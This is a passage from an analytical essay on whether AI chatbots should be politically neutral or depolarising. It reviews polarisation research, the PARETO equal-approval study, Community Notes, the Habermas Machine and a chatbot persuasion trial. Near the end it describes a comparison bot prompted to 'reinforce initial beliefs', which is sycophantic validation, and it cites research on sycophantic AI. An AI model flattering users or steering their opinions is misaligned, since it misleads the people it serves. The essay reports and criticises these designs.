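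The democratic argument for depolarisation starts from the concern that voters hostile to the other party might tolerate undemocratic behaviour by their own. Most Americans say they support democratic principles, but a majority would vote for a candidate of their own party who had violated them. Suppose a voter learns that their party's candidate tried to throw out valid ballots. In a two-party system, the voter can punish the candidate only by helping the other party. The more they dread that party, the more cheating they may overlook.

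This reasoning is plausible, but researchers disagree about whether hostility has this effect. In their review, *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, Druckman, Green and Iyengar call the question "hotly debated", with some scholars predicting dire consequences and others doubting that hostility weakens support for democratic norms at all.

### Conflict, choice and equality

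Even if hostility does harm democracy, a developer might have reasons not to reduce division. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2000) argues that democracy requires conflict. She criticises theorists who hope that free and equal citizens could reach a rational consensus through fair deliberation. She argues that people hold values that no argument can reconcile, so every consensus excludes someone and reflects who had the power to settle the matter. She accepts that compromises are possible, but sees them as pauses in a continuing confrontation.

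Mouffe also argues that too much consensus is harmful. When the main parties stop offering clearly different positions, she says, some citizens lose interest in politics and others put their passions into conflicts over identity or other issues that elections can't settle. A model that steered millions of users towards the centre might have the same effect, although her argument is theoretical and she offers no measurements to support it.

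Mouffe's argument counts against some forms of depolarisation more than others. She wants democratic politics to turn enemies into adversaries. People try to destroy an enemy, but they accept an adversary's right to defend ideas they oppose. She calls a struggle between enemies antagonism and a struggle between adversaries agonism. A developer could aim for this change without wanting anyone to moderate their views. A feeling thermometer would measure it poorly, because a voter can feel very cold towards a party and still accept its right to govern after it wins.

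A second objection is that depolarisation could leave voters without a clear choice. In 1950 many American political scientists thought the country's parties were too similar. That year the American Political Science Association published a report whose first part, *The Need for Greater Party Responsibility*, argued that voters have "an actual choice" only when they can tell the parties apart by their proposals. If politicians regularly form coalitions across party lines, voters can't easily tell whom to reward or blame for the results.

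The report also predicted that clearer programmes would not make the parties differ more sharply or put an "ideological wall" between them, reasoning that American voters had no real ideological division. That prediction has not held up well. According to Voelkel and colleagues, hostility towards the other party rose by 21.9 points between 1978 and 2016. The rise weakens the assurance that voters can have distinct parties without risking such a division, though it doesn't show that clearer programmes caused the hostility.

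The argument for choice is about parties, so it doesn't require voters to hold extreme opinions. But it does limit what a depolarising model should tell them. A model can truthfully say that many supporters of both parties favour faster screening of immigrants. If it stops there, the user may conclude that it matters little which party wins, even if one has promised to halve immigration and the other to expand it. An accurate answer would cover both where voters agree and how the parties' programmes differ.

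### Treating unequal causes as equal faults

Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, argue that polarisation researchers often ignore what the two sides want and how much power each has. When a group with less power demands equality, people who benefit from the existing order often resist, and polarisation rises. Someone who looks only at the rise may blame both sides equally. Their main example is Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence and racism. They say scholars should not equate it with Stop the Steal, the campaign to overturn the 2020 presidential election.

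Under the usual measures of polarisation, a rise in support for equal rights can count as a harm. Suppose two groups both score 40 out of 100 on support for equal rights for a minority. If one group moves to 80 and the other stays at 40, the gap between them grows from 0 to 40, which a developer who rewards small gaps would count as a harm. The same developer would give a perfect score whether both groups rose to 80 or both stayed at 40.

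Something similar has happened in the United States. Kreiss and McGregor cite surveys in which White Democrats and White Republicans moved further apart on racial attitudes, mainly because the Democrats became more supportive of Black Americans. They call this polarisation a good thing. They also point out that researchers compare the present with a less polarised period, and that during part of that period both parties generally upheld White rule in the South.

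The argument is strong against any developer who treats a smaller gap as good in itself, but it is harder to turn into instructions for a model. Kreiss and McGregor judge a movement by whether it advances equality, but both sides of a dispute over university admissions, for instance, may say they are defending equal treatment. Kreiss and McGregor also describe the Republican Party as increasingly extreme and anti-democratic, and a developer who built that judgement into a model could no longer claim to favour neither party.

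Yet even Kreiss and McGregor accept that groups in a democracy have to recognise one another as legitimate, and that polarisation becomes a problem when people no longer do so or no longer trust the other side to hold fair elections. This is close to Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies. But according to Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, people who reject the basis of pluralist democracy cannot take part as legitimate adversaries.

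### Reducing hostility without reducing disagreement

The main reply to all these objections is that people can become less hostile without agreeing more. Stray makes this reply in a paper on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. Hendrix (2021), who interviewed Stray for *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, explains that the paper's goal is "conflict transformation", or making conflict more constructive instead of suppressing it.

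The megastudy shows that a treatment can reduce hostility without asking anyone to change their mind about a policy. Its most effective treatment against hostility, a video of British people who bonded despite their political disagreements, lowered it by 10.5 points. Two treatments that emphasised how much the parties' supporters agree lowered it by only about 3.3 points each. One of those was a simple chatbot that asked participants to guess where Democrats and Republicans stood and then told them the answer. People apparently don't need to believe that their opponents agree with them in order to like them better.

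This reply answers Mouffe and the 1950 report fairly well, since it preserves both the disagreement and the choice between parties. It only partly answers Kreiss and McGregor, who ask whether citizens should feel warmly towards people who deny them equal rights. Suppose a gay user is angry at a party that has promised to end same-sex marriage. Telling the user how much they have in common with the party's voters may be accurate, but it puts the burden of reconciliation on the person who stands to lose their rights. The model could instead correct any false beliefs the user has about those voters without trying to reduce the user's anger.

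Reducing support for undemocratic practices answers this objection better. The megastudy asked Democrats and Republicans the same questions about their own party, such as whether it should refuse to accept an election it loses. The wording favours neither side, but in the group that did no exercise, Republicans expressed more support for undemocratic practices and Democrats expressed more support for partisan violence. A model could apply one standard to everyone without implying that both parties always meet it equally well.

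### Does lower hostility protect democracy?

If hostility makes people tolerate undemocratic behaviour, reducing hostility should make them less tolerant of that behaviour. *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) tested this in five experiments with 12,341 Americans. In most of them, participants played a trust game, in which they exchanged money with someone from the other party. How the exchange went changed how they felt about that party's supporters. The fifth experiment combined three other treatments to check whether the result depended on the game.

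The changes in feeling were large, equivalent to reversing about three decades of growth in affective polarisation. Yet Broockman and colleagues found no evidence that participants became less willing to endorse violations of democratic norms, overlook their own politicians' failings or oppose compromise. The experiments even included information about participants' actual representatives in Congress. Warmer feelings did change how people treated one another personally, which suggests that the treatments worked but that their effect on feelings did not carry over to political choices.

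*Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes* (Voelkel, Chu and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from 8,385 participants and three treatments that earlier research had shown to reduce hostility. One treatment asked people to think of a friend from the other party, and another corrected exaggerated beliefs about opponents. The treatments reduced hostility, but they did not reduce support for undemocratic candidates, for violations of democratic principles or for political violence.

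Three treatments might all lack whatever changes democratic attitudes. The megastudy tested 25, so it could show whether the treatments that reduced hostility most also improved other attitudes most. A correlation of 1 would mean the two effects rose and fell together perfectly across treatments, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Attitude | Correlation with the effect on hostility |
|---|---|
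| Distrust of people in general | 0.73 |
| Reluctance to have contact with the other side | 0.71 |
| Opposition to cooperation between the parties | 0.60 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates of one's own party | 0.56 |
| Rejection of facts that favour the other side | 0.45 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | −0.02 |

Before seeing the results, 98 academics and 51 practitioners had predicted much stronger links with the last two attitudes, with correlations of about 0.5. The data don't entirely rule this out for undemocratic practices, because with only 25 treatments, an observed correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value from roughly −0.2 to 0.6. For partisan violence, the experts were almost certainly too optimistic.

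The link between hostility and support for undemocratic candidates is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to protect democracy by reducing hostility. It also makes sense that feelings towards the other side matter more when choosing a candidate than when answering a question about rules. A voter can decide whether a party may ignore a court ruling without thinking about the other side, but voting against their own candidate helps that side.

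However, only six treatments clearly reduced support for undemocratic candidates. The two with the strongest effects were the survey results on opponents' support for undemocratic actions and the video about the collapse of democracy. Neither was among the four treatments that reduced hostility most. Those four also reduced support for undemocratic candidates, but at least two of them praised democracy. One told participants that Americans share an identity that includes supporting democracy and rejecting violence. Another ended with a video about how democracy lets people with different views work together. These messages may have changed attitudes to candidates directly rather than by reducing hostility.

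A developer mainly concerned with democracy therefore has better options than reducing hostility in general. The treatment that most reduced support for undemocratic practices asked participants to guess how many of their opponents supported such practices, then showed them survey results that were much lower than most had guessed. A plausible explanation is that people are more willing to break the rules when they expect the other side to break them first. A model could easily give such figures when a user claims that the other party would never accept defeat. This needn't conflict with neutrality, since it only requires accurate information, but the model would need recent surveys and would have to report unfavourable findings about either party as readily as favourable ones.

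### How long the effects last, and where

About two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues questioned 8,644 participants again in a follow-up that covered ten of the most effective treatments. Six of the ten still reduced hostility, but the average effect on hostility had shrunk to 32% of its original size, and the average effect on support for undemocratic practices to 7%. The researchers concluded that lasting change would probably require stronger or repeated treatments.

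The results above also come only from the United States. Harteveld, Berntzen and colleagues ran an experiment with about 18,000 people in nine democracies, described in the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* (2026). The researchers told one group that supporters of their most-liked and least-liked parties had a lot in common, and asked them to list at least three similarities. In six countries this raised warmth towards the disliked party's supporters by about 3 to 10 points, although the American increase of about 3 points could have been due to chance.

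Across all nine countries, participants who wrote about similarities became less inclined to avoid opponents or discriminate against them. They also became more supportive of everyone's right to vote and of the disliked party's right to stand in elections. Their support for political aggression and satisfaction with democracy didn't change. Berntzen concludes that polarisation does weaken democratic norms and that researchers have drawn the wrong conclusions about other countries from American results.

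The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. In Britain, Poland, Germany and Sweden, some personal and some political attitudes improved, though not always the same ones. In Italy, participants felt warmer towards opponents but became more aggressive and less supportive of democratic norms. The United States showed almost no effect beyond the small rise in warmth. The exercise may also have changed political attitudes by some means other than warmth, since a few shifted in countries where warmth did not. A developer can reasonably expect less hostility to bring some democratic benefit in some countries, but shouldn't assume it will for a model released worldwide.

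All these experiments measured attitudes after one short exercise, so they could have missed effects that build up slowly. *Third Time's the Charm?*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes tests of three treatments that last several weeks, to find out whether this explains why the experiments' results differ from those of older surveys, which linked hostility to weak democratic norms. The question matters especially for AI models because many people talk to the same model every day, and a small effect from each conversation could fade, like those in the megastudy, or accumulate.

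## Balancing approval between opposed groups

Neutrality and depolarisation would be easier to reconcile if people who disagree about a policy could still agree on what makes a good answer about it. Maximum equal approval, the standard Stray proposed in 2025, relies on this possibility. It picks the answer that both sides of a dispute approve of equally and as highly as possible. This is a form of neutrality because both sides' approval counts equally. It also resembles depolarisation because a developer who adopts it has to look for answers that opponents can share.

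### Agreeing about the answer

The idea comes from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, where the test is whether the main parties to a dispute would accept that an article presents their views accurately, even if they still disagree with each other. Stray turned this test into a survey in which people on each side read an answer and say whether it fairly represents their view alongside other views.

As an illustration, Stray asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. One answer concluded that it wasn't, another that it might be, and a third set out arguments for both conclusions. Stray didn't survey anyone about these answers, but expected the third to do best.

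Stray's moral argument for the standard is that the people on both sides deserve equal respect, even though one side's opinion may be much worse than the other's. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) add the practical argument that neutrality lets opponents trust the same source of information. They think a society needs some models that people on all sides use and trust, but that not every model has to be neutral.

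The standard measures an answer's effect on readers, but only whether they approve of it, not whether it changes their opinions. An answer can persuade many people and still pass, as long as both sides consider it fair. A rule against persuasion would give the model a direct incentive to hide good arguments, but this standard does not.

### The definition step by step

Let x be a prompt and y a possible answer. Stray and colleagues write s₁(x, y) for one group's approval of the answer and s₂(x, y) for the other group's. Each score can be the percentage of the group that approves or the group's average rating.

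They then discard every answer that could be better for one group without being worse for the other. An answer y survives only if there is no other answer y′ with

s₁(x, y′) ≥ s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y′) ≥ s₂(x, y),

where at least one of the two scores is strictly higher. The surviving answers form the Pareto frontier, P(x). If one answer scores (0.5, 0.5) and another scores (0.6, 0.7), the answer at (0.5, 0.5) drops out, because both groups prefer the alternative.

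Finally, they choose the most balanced answer on the frontier:

y* = the y in P(x) with the smallest f(s₁(x, y), s₂(x, y)).

The function f measures imbalance, and its simplest version is |s₁ − s₂|. The frontier has to come first, because without it an answer that both groups hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

Under certain assumptions, exactly one pair of scores meets the definition. Along the frontier, one group's score can rise only if the other's falls. If the frontier has no gaps and runs from answers that one group likes better to answers that the other likes better, it must cross the line s₁ = s₂ somewhere. It can't cross twice. Of two points on that line, such as (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.7), the higher one is better for both groups, so the lower one isn't on the frontier. (Several wordings might still share the winning scores.)

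Stray and colleagues defend the assumption about gaps by noting that small changes of wording can shift approval slightly. They also assume that some answers favour one group and some favour the other, but this isn't quite enough to guarantee a point of equal approval on the frontier. If one answer scored (0.9, 0.8) and no other answer did better with either group, the frontier would consist of that single, unequal point. This is unlikely on a controversial question, where each side usually prefers an answer that argues its own case.

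The choice of f can matter in practice because researchers can test only a few answers. Suppose only two answers are on the frontier, one at (0.50, 0.52) and the other at (0.80, 0.51). A version of f that minimises the difference between the scores selects the first, although the second is much better for one group and barely worse for the other. A version that maximises the lower score selects the second. Stray and colleagues tried both versions, and a third based on the ratio of the scores, and got nearly the same results with all three.

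### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues surveyed 7,434 Americans to find out whether people who disagree can approve of the same answers, and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 issues on which people disagree mainly about values, such as abortion, the death penalty and school vouchers. For each issue, they defined two sides using a question adapted from established opinion surveys. On abortion, one side wants it to be legal in all or most cases, and the other wants it illegal in all or most cases.

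A participant's side therefore depended on their opinion about that issue, whichever party they supported. Westwood and colleagues had instead asked people whether answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. This difference mattered because most participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others.

The researchers took ten prompts per issue from Reddit and edited them lightly. Some were neutral, while others were charged, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" For each of the 200 prompts, they collected eight answers of about 150 words, or 1,600 in all. Five of the eight were the default answers of Llama Maverick, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three. Two argued for opposite sides, and the third combined them into a balanced answer with a short opening, a paragraph of equal length for each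 side and a closing paragraph about the trade-offs.

Each participant stated a position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). A score of 0.68 is therefore an average rating a little below "agree" (0.75), not the percentage of people who approved.

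On average only about 19 people read each answer, so the results compare the types of answer on whole issues rather than on single prompts.

| Answer | Conservative side's approval | Liberal side's approval | Issues on the frontier (of 20) | Issues where it was the most balanced answer on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
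| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |

Three of these rows show why equal approval alone is not enough. Grok's default answers score almost the same with both sides, at 0.60 and 0.61, but they aren't on the frontier, because the balanced answers have the same gap of 0.01 and score 0.08 higher with each side. GPT's default answers can't be ruled out this way, because the liberal side likes them slightly better than the balanced ones (0.72 versus 0.69). They lose to the balanced answers at the next step, because their gap between the sides is 0.12 rather than 0.01.

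Grok's even average is also partly an accident, because its leanings on different issues cancelled out. Its answers did better with the liberal side on issues such as abortion and with the conservative side on issues such as deportation. The lower of its two scores on each issue averaged 0.56, which implies an average gap of about 0.09 (0.60 + 0.61 − 2 × 0.56). The same calculation for the balanced answers gives about 0.03. Stray and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the best answer for each issue.

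On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. On school vouchers and on whether the Constitution should protect hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70. People who disagreed strongly could therefore approve of the same text. However, the study doesn't show that GPT is the most neutral model, because the researchers didn't ask the other four for balanced answers. Newer versions have since replaced these models.

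### What balance costs

The study suggests that people would usually be only modestly tempted to abandon a balanced model for one that takes their side. On average, the conservative side's approval fell from 0.74 for an answer that argued its case to 0.68 for a balanced one, and the liberal side's fell from 0.75 to 0.69.

Balance reduced approval much more on some issues. Approval fell by 26% among people who want abortion to be illegal, and by 14% among people who want to move money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who object to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote about a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". This explanation is plausible, but a weak paragraph against abortion could also have caused the 26% drop, since two paragraphs of equal length don't necessarily contain equally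 good arguments.

The size of the loss also depends on what participants are asked. Agreement that the answer was fair fell by no more than 2% on average when participants read a balanced answer instead of one that took their side. People apparently like hearing their own case but still recognise a balanced answer as fair. Stray's original test asked about fair representation, so the main results, which use general approval, probably overstate how much a balanced answer would lose on that test.

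Charged prompts lowered approval, especially for the default answers. But the participants were judging replies to other people's questions. Someone who had typed an angry question might have less patience with a paragraph giving the other side's view.

### Approval and truth

People can approve of a wrong answer. Suppose the question is whether vaccines cause autism. An accurate answer might score 0.85 with people who accept the evidence and 0.25 with people who don't, while an answer that gives both claims equal space might score 0.50 with each group. Neither answer scores higher with both groups, so both are on the frontier, and the rule picks the falsely balanced one.

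Stray and colleagues reply that people object to misleading arguments from the other side, so an answer that contains them loses approval. In the vaccine example, people who accept the evidence might give the equal-space answer an approval of only 0.30, which would move the point of equal approval towards the accurate answer. The researchers cite work on crowd-sourced fact-checking in which a similarly partisan process was effective.

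This reply is only partly convincing. How far the equal point moves depends on how strongly each side objects, and people with false beliefs can object just as strongly as people with true ones. Stray and colleagues also argue that most real controversies involve disagreements about values, including about which sources to trust. That is a good reason to use the standard for questions such as whether to tax carbon, but not for questions with a clear factual answer.

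PARETO cannot settle the matter because the researchers deliberately excluded factual disputes. An earlier proposal in *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025) had included factual questions on which experts largely agree. Until someone tests such questions, a developer should seek equal approval only on the part of a question that depends on values.

### Readers who see fairness as hostility

People with strong opinions on an issue tend to see even-handed coverage of it as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. If supporters and opponents of a strike read the same careful report, both groups may conclude that the journalist was on the other side. Improving an AI model's arguments for one side can also make its answer seem less fair to the other.

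Stray replies that the standard requires only the highest approval that both sides can reach together, even if that is low. On the Gaza question, Stray guesses that it might be as low as 20%. The standard can still identify the best available answer, but a model whose answer four-fifths of each side reject would hardly be a source that everyone trusts. Approval was much higher on the 20 American issues in PARETO, but researchers have not yet tested the standard on a war.

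A harder problem is that the rule can't distinguish a biased answer from a harsh audience. If one group is more suspicious than the other and rates every AI answer 0.1 lower than it deserves, the developer would have to slant the answers towards that group to equalise approval, even though nothing was wrong with them before.

In PARETO the two sides seem to have been about equally generous. They gave 0.74 and 0.75 to answers that argued their own case, and 0.47 and 0.48 to answers that argued against it. This might change if people knew that their ratings would shape a popular model, since each side could then gain by withholding approval, an incentive the participants didn't have.

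### Equal weight and unequal power

Stray and colleagues acknowledge another objection, which they trace to the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon. If one side oppresses the other, treating them equally may preserve the existing situation. Kreiss and McGregor's complaint that polarisation researchers ignore power applies here too.

The researchers give three replies. First, less powerful groups are often minorities, and equal approval helps minorities by giving a small side as much weight as a large one. Second, favouring the weaker side would drive the stronger side to other sources of information, which would make every other dispute harder to resolve. Third, people often disagree about which side is more powerful, so equality is a sensible starting point. The researchers accept that unequal weights may sometimes be better, but leave those cases to future work.

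The reply about minorities works only when the smaller side is also the weaker one. If most people want higher taxes on the wealthy, the rule gives extra weight to a minority that includes many of the wealthy. The rule also balances positions rather than the people a policy affects. Transgender athletes are a tiny part of either side in the dispute over which teams they may join, so their approval hardly changes either side's average.

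PARETO didn't address the empirical question of whether favouring a weaker side would drive people away. For a developer, the strongest argument is probably that power is itself disputed, because favouring weaker sides would mean judging which side has less power in thousands of disputes across many countries.

### Who counts as a side

PARETO assumed two sides per issue. Many disputes have more, and a model also has to answer questions for which no researcher has defined the sides. Including every position would make answers very long, so someone has to decide which ones matter enough to include.

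Stray and colleagues suggest choosing which positions to include in an answer by how many supporters they have. If an answer has room for k positions and the population has n people, a method called proportionally representative clustering guarantees representation to any group of at least n/k people with sufficiently similar views. With 1,000 people and five positions, a group would need 200 members to be guaranteed representation.

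This protects fairly large minorities but not small ones. Guaranteeing a place for the mixed view on gun control, which had about 5% support in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, would take 20 positions. Stray is doubtful that researchers can survey more than about three to five groups per question. A rule based on numbers also gives people a reason to fake support for a position, for instance by planting text where developers will collect it for training.

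Stray doesn't think the number of people who hold a view should always decide whether a model presents it. A model needn't give the arguments for a flat earth whenever someone asks about the planet's shape, but Stray would have it present them to a user who believes the earth is flat, so that the better arguments can win.

### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, already rewards agreement between opponents on a large scale. Its Community Notes system lets users write notes that correct misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Until February 2022, X displayed a note if a large enough majority of raters found it helpful. It then adopted a formula that looks for support from people who usually disagree. The predicted rating that rater u gives to note n is

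μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is the rater's generosity, and iₙ is how helpful the note seems regardless of viewpoint. fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a line. The program calculates these positions from the ratings, placing people who rate notes alike close together. If a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, fᵤ × fₙ is positive and the predicted rating goes up. A note is displayed only if its iₙ is at least 0.40 and it passes some other checks.

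Suppose 90 raters at position +1 all call a note helpful (a rating of 1) and 10 raters at −1 all call it unhelpful (0). The old rule required 84% support, so it would have displayed the note. Under the new formula, if μ is 0.2 and everyone is equally generous, the ratings fit exactly when iₙ is 0.3 and fₙ is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The note falls short of 0.40, and more supporters at +1 wouldn't help. (The real program also shrinks its estimates towards zero, so its numbers would differ.)

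This resembles maximum equal approval, but a note doesn't need equal support, and X doesn't search for the best possible note. The method's caution also limits its coverage. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that only about 13% of posts with at least one note have one on display. Displayed notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, whereas half of all reposts happen within about six hours. A chatbot has to answer every question immediately, so it can't wait for opponents to agree.

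Bertani and colleagues compared ratings from the months before and after the switch. Contributors became less neatly divided into two opposing camps (a score for this division fell from 0.74 to 0.65), but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. One possible reason is that new contributors had to build up a record of ratings before they could write notes, and spotting a flaw in a note is easier than verifying its sources. This was not a randomised experiment, so other changes at X may also have contributed. Still, the result suggests that rewarding agreement between camps will not necessarily make people friendlier.

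The formula also recognises too few kinds of disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reanalysed 212.9 million ratings and found that raters were divided along a second line as well as between left and right. It interprets this second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

Some notes with at least 100 ratings barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on this other line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But two people with the same politics can disagree deeply about a health agency, and a system with only one dividing line doesn't count their agreement on a note as agreement between opponents. A developer who defined every dispute as left against right would make the same mistake. PARETO reduces this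 risk by defining separate sides for each issue, though each issue still has only one dividing line.

### From approval to less division

PARETO didn't measure whether any answer reduced division. Participants gave their opinions only before reading the answers, and nobody asked how they felt about the other side or what they thought its members believed. Someone could approve of a balanced answer on abortion and still have the same opinion, the same dislike of opponents and the same exaggerated picture of them. Reading a fair account of the other side's reasons might well make that picture more accurate, but this is a guess. Stray's 2025 proposal included measuring opinions before and after, but the published study left this out.

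Some people want the standard to do more than Stray claims it does. In Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, the peacebuilder Lena Slachmuijlder welcomes the idea of a model that engages fairly with all sides, but says the goal should be to reduce harm and polarisation. Equal approval might serve that goal, but a developer who adopts it would have to check whether it does.

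*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system, the Habermas Machine, which writes statements that a group of people can jointly endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The researchers tested it in several experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five.

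Members of a group first write their opinions privately on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The program then uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election. Members rank the leading statements and criticise the winner, and the program uses their criticisms to revise it.

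Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a bonus for good statements, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with professionals.

Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side. A group that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. In one set of groups, the share that reached unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read and rated one another's opinions, agreement did not change. This suggests that the mediated process reduced issue polarisation, and that exposure to opposing views alone was not enough to do so.

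The machine achieved this while giving weight to minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the round of criticism. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Opinions also sometimes moved in the same political direction across groups. In a sample chosen to represent the British population, support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. The study found no sign that slanted statements had caused such shifts, but a developer who wanted neutrality of effect would still have to decide whether the shifts were acceptable. The study also didn't measure hostility, so it is unclear whether people liked their opponents any better.

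Later work has questioned both the aim and its practicality. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant consensus to be the goal of deliberation, and that a program which maximises it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply that common ground can include a clear statement of a group's disagreements.

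They also list problems that maximum equal approval shares. People may misstate their opinions to influence the result, and a program that seeks endorsement from a very large group may produce bland statements. Nobody knows whether participants would act in good faith if a real decision depended on the outcome. For large groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table and then combining the results in stages, so that people can check each step. Participants would still have to read, write and come back for further rounds. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes to reduce this burden by letting AI representatives deliberate for them.

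The Habermas Machine's 8-point rise in agreement came from a process in which people worked on a shared statement and saw their criticisms change it. Someone who asks a chatbot about abortion reads a single answer alone. Even if both sides would approve of that answer equally, the Habermas Machine's results don't show that reading it would bring anyone closer to their opponents.

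## Moving people to the middle: a trial of a depolarising chatbot against a neutral one

A developer can also tell a chatbot to move people towards the middle. In December 2024, Walter tested this aim against neutrality. One group of Americans talked to a bot that argued for the middle position on support for Ukraine, and another talked to a bot instructed to leave their opinions unchanged. A second experiment, in August 2025, compared the depolarising bot with paid human persuaders and a page of text.

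### Six minutes on Ukraine

Participants first chose one of seven policies for the next US administration, from stopping all support for Ukraine (1) to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win (7). The middle option (4) was to keep support at its current level. Walter excluded people who chose this option, because the depolarising bot would have had nowhere to move them, and randomly assigned the other 811 to one of the two bots. Both bots ran on GPT-4o and received the participant's starting opinion. The conversations lasted up to six minutes.

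The depolarising bot's system prompt contained two lists of arguments, one for people who wanted less support and one for people who wanted more. The bot's instructions were to ask for participants' reasons, offer two arguments at once and say that the current level was the best option. If someone at 7 refused to accept 4, the bot could try to persuade them to accept 6.

| After the conversation | "Neutral" bot (418 people) | Depolarising bot (393 people) |
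|---|---|---|
| Closer to the middle | 9.1% | 32.8% |
| Same opinion | 83.7% | 62.1% |
| Further from the middle | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Same distance, opposite side | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Compared with the neutral bot, the depolarising bot reduced the average distance from the middle by 0.39 points (d of about 0.42). Walter describes this as a fall of roughly 20 percentage points, though "20%" would be clearer. Everyone started one, two or three points from the middle, and 0.39 is about a fifth of 2. The effect was a little smaller when measured by the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative, which shrank by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58.

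Liberals moved 0.17 points towards less support and conservatives 0.11 points towards more. The bot changed many opinions without helping either side much. It would nearly satisfy a rule that only requires the average shift across all users to be zero, even though it was designed to change minds.

About a month later, Walter surveyed 70% of the participants again. The follow-up used a different researcher name and page design, so that people wouldn't connect it with the experiment. The effect was still statistically significant, which makes it less likely that participants had merely given the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

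Feelings changed much less than opinions. After the conversation, the two groups felt about equally warm towards people who disagreed with them, and were about equally likely to think those people shared their moral values. The depolarising bot's group reported understanding such people better. However, that group had scored 2.5 points higher on understanding before the conversation, and Walter compared only the scores afterwards, so the bot may not have caused all of the difference. The group had also started 2.7 points colder, which could hide a small improvement in warmth.

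### A bot that agreed with everyone

Walter calls the comparison bot neutral, but its system prompt instructed it to "reinforce initial beliefs". It had to supply evidence for whatever the participant already thought and avoid questions that might raise doubts. For example, it defended ending support for Ukraine to participants who wanted that, and increasing support to those who wanted more.

This is validation, which is easy to mistake for neutrality because neither involves arguing with the user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) distinguishes a sycophantic model, which supports the user's views, from a neutral one, which presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Walter's bot treated the two sides alike only in the sense of reflective neutrality, since it told each side what it wanted to hear.

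Validation can also change people. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that an assistant that offers only examples that fit users' hypotheses can make them more certain without bringing them closer to the truth. In its experiment, people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average.

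The 0.39-point difference may therefore overstate how far the depolarising bot would outperform a neutral one. The validating bot doesn't seem to have made many people more extreme, since slightly more of its users moved towards the middle than away from it. But it may have kept some people where they were, when a bot that explained both sides might have moved them to the middle and narrowed the difference.

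The same problem affects participants' reactions to the conversations. They enjoyed the depolarising bot less than the other one, trusted it less and came away slightly less certain of their opinions. The other bot was instructed to make people feel validated and confident, so nobody can tell from this comparison which bot caused the differences.

### The middle is a position too

Keeping support for Ukraine at its current level is a policy that people on both sides can reject on principle. One person may think the United States should stay out of the war, and another that limited aid only prolongs it. The policy also depends on the date. If Congress had doubled the aid a week before the experiment, the same system prompt would have led the bot to argue for twice as much.

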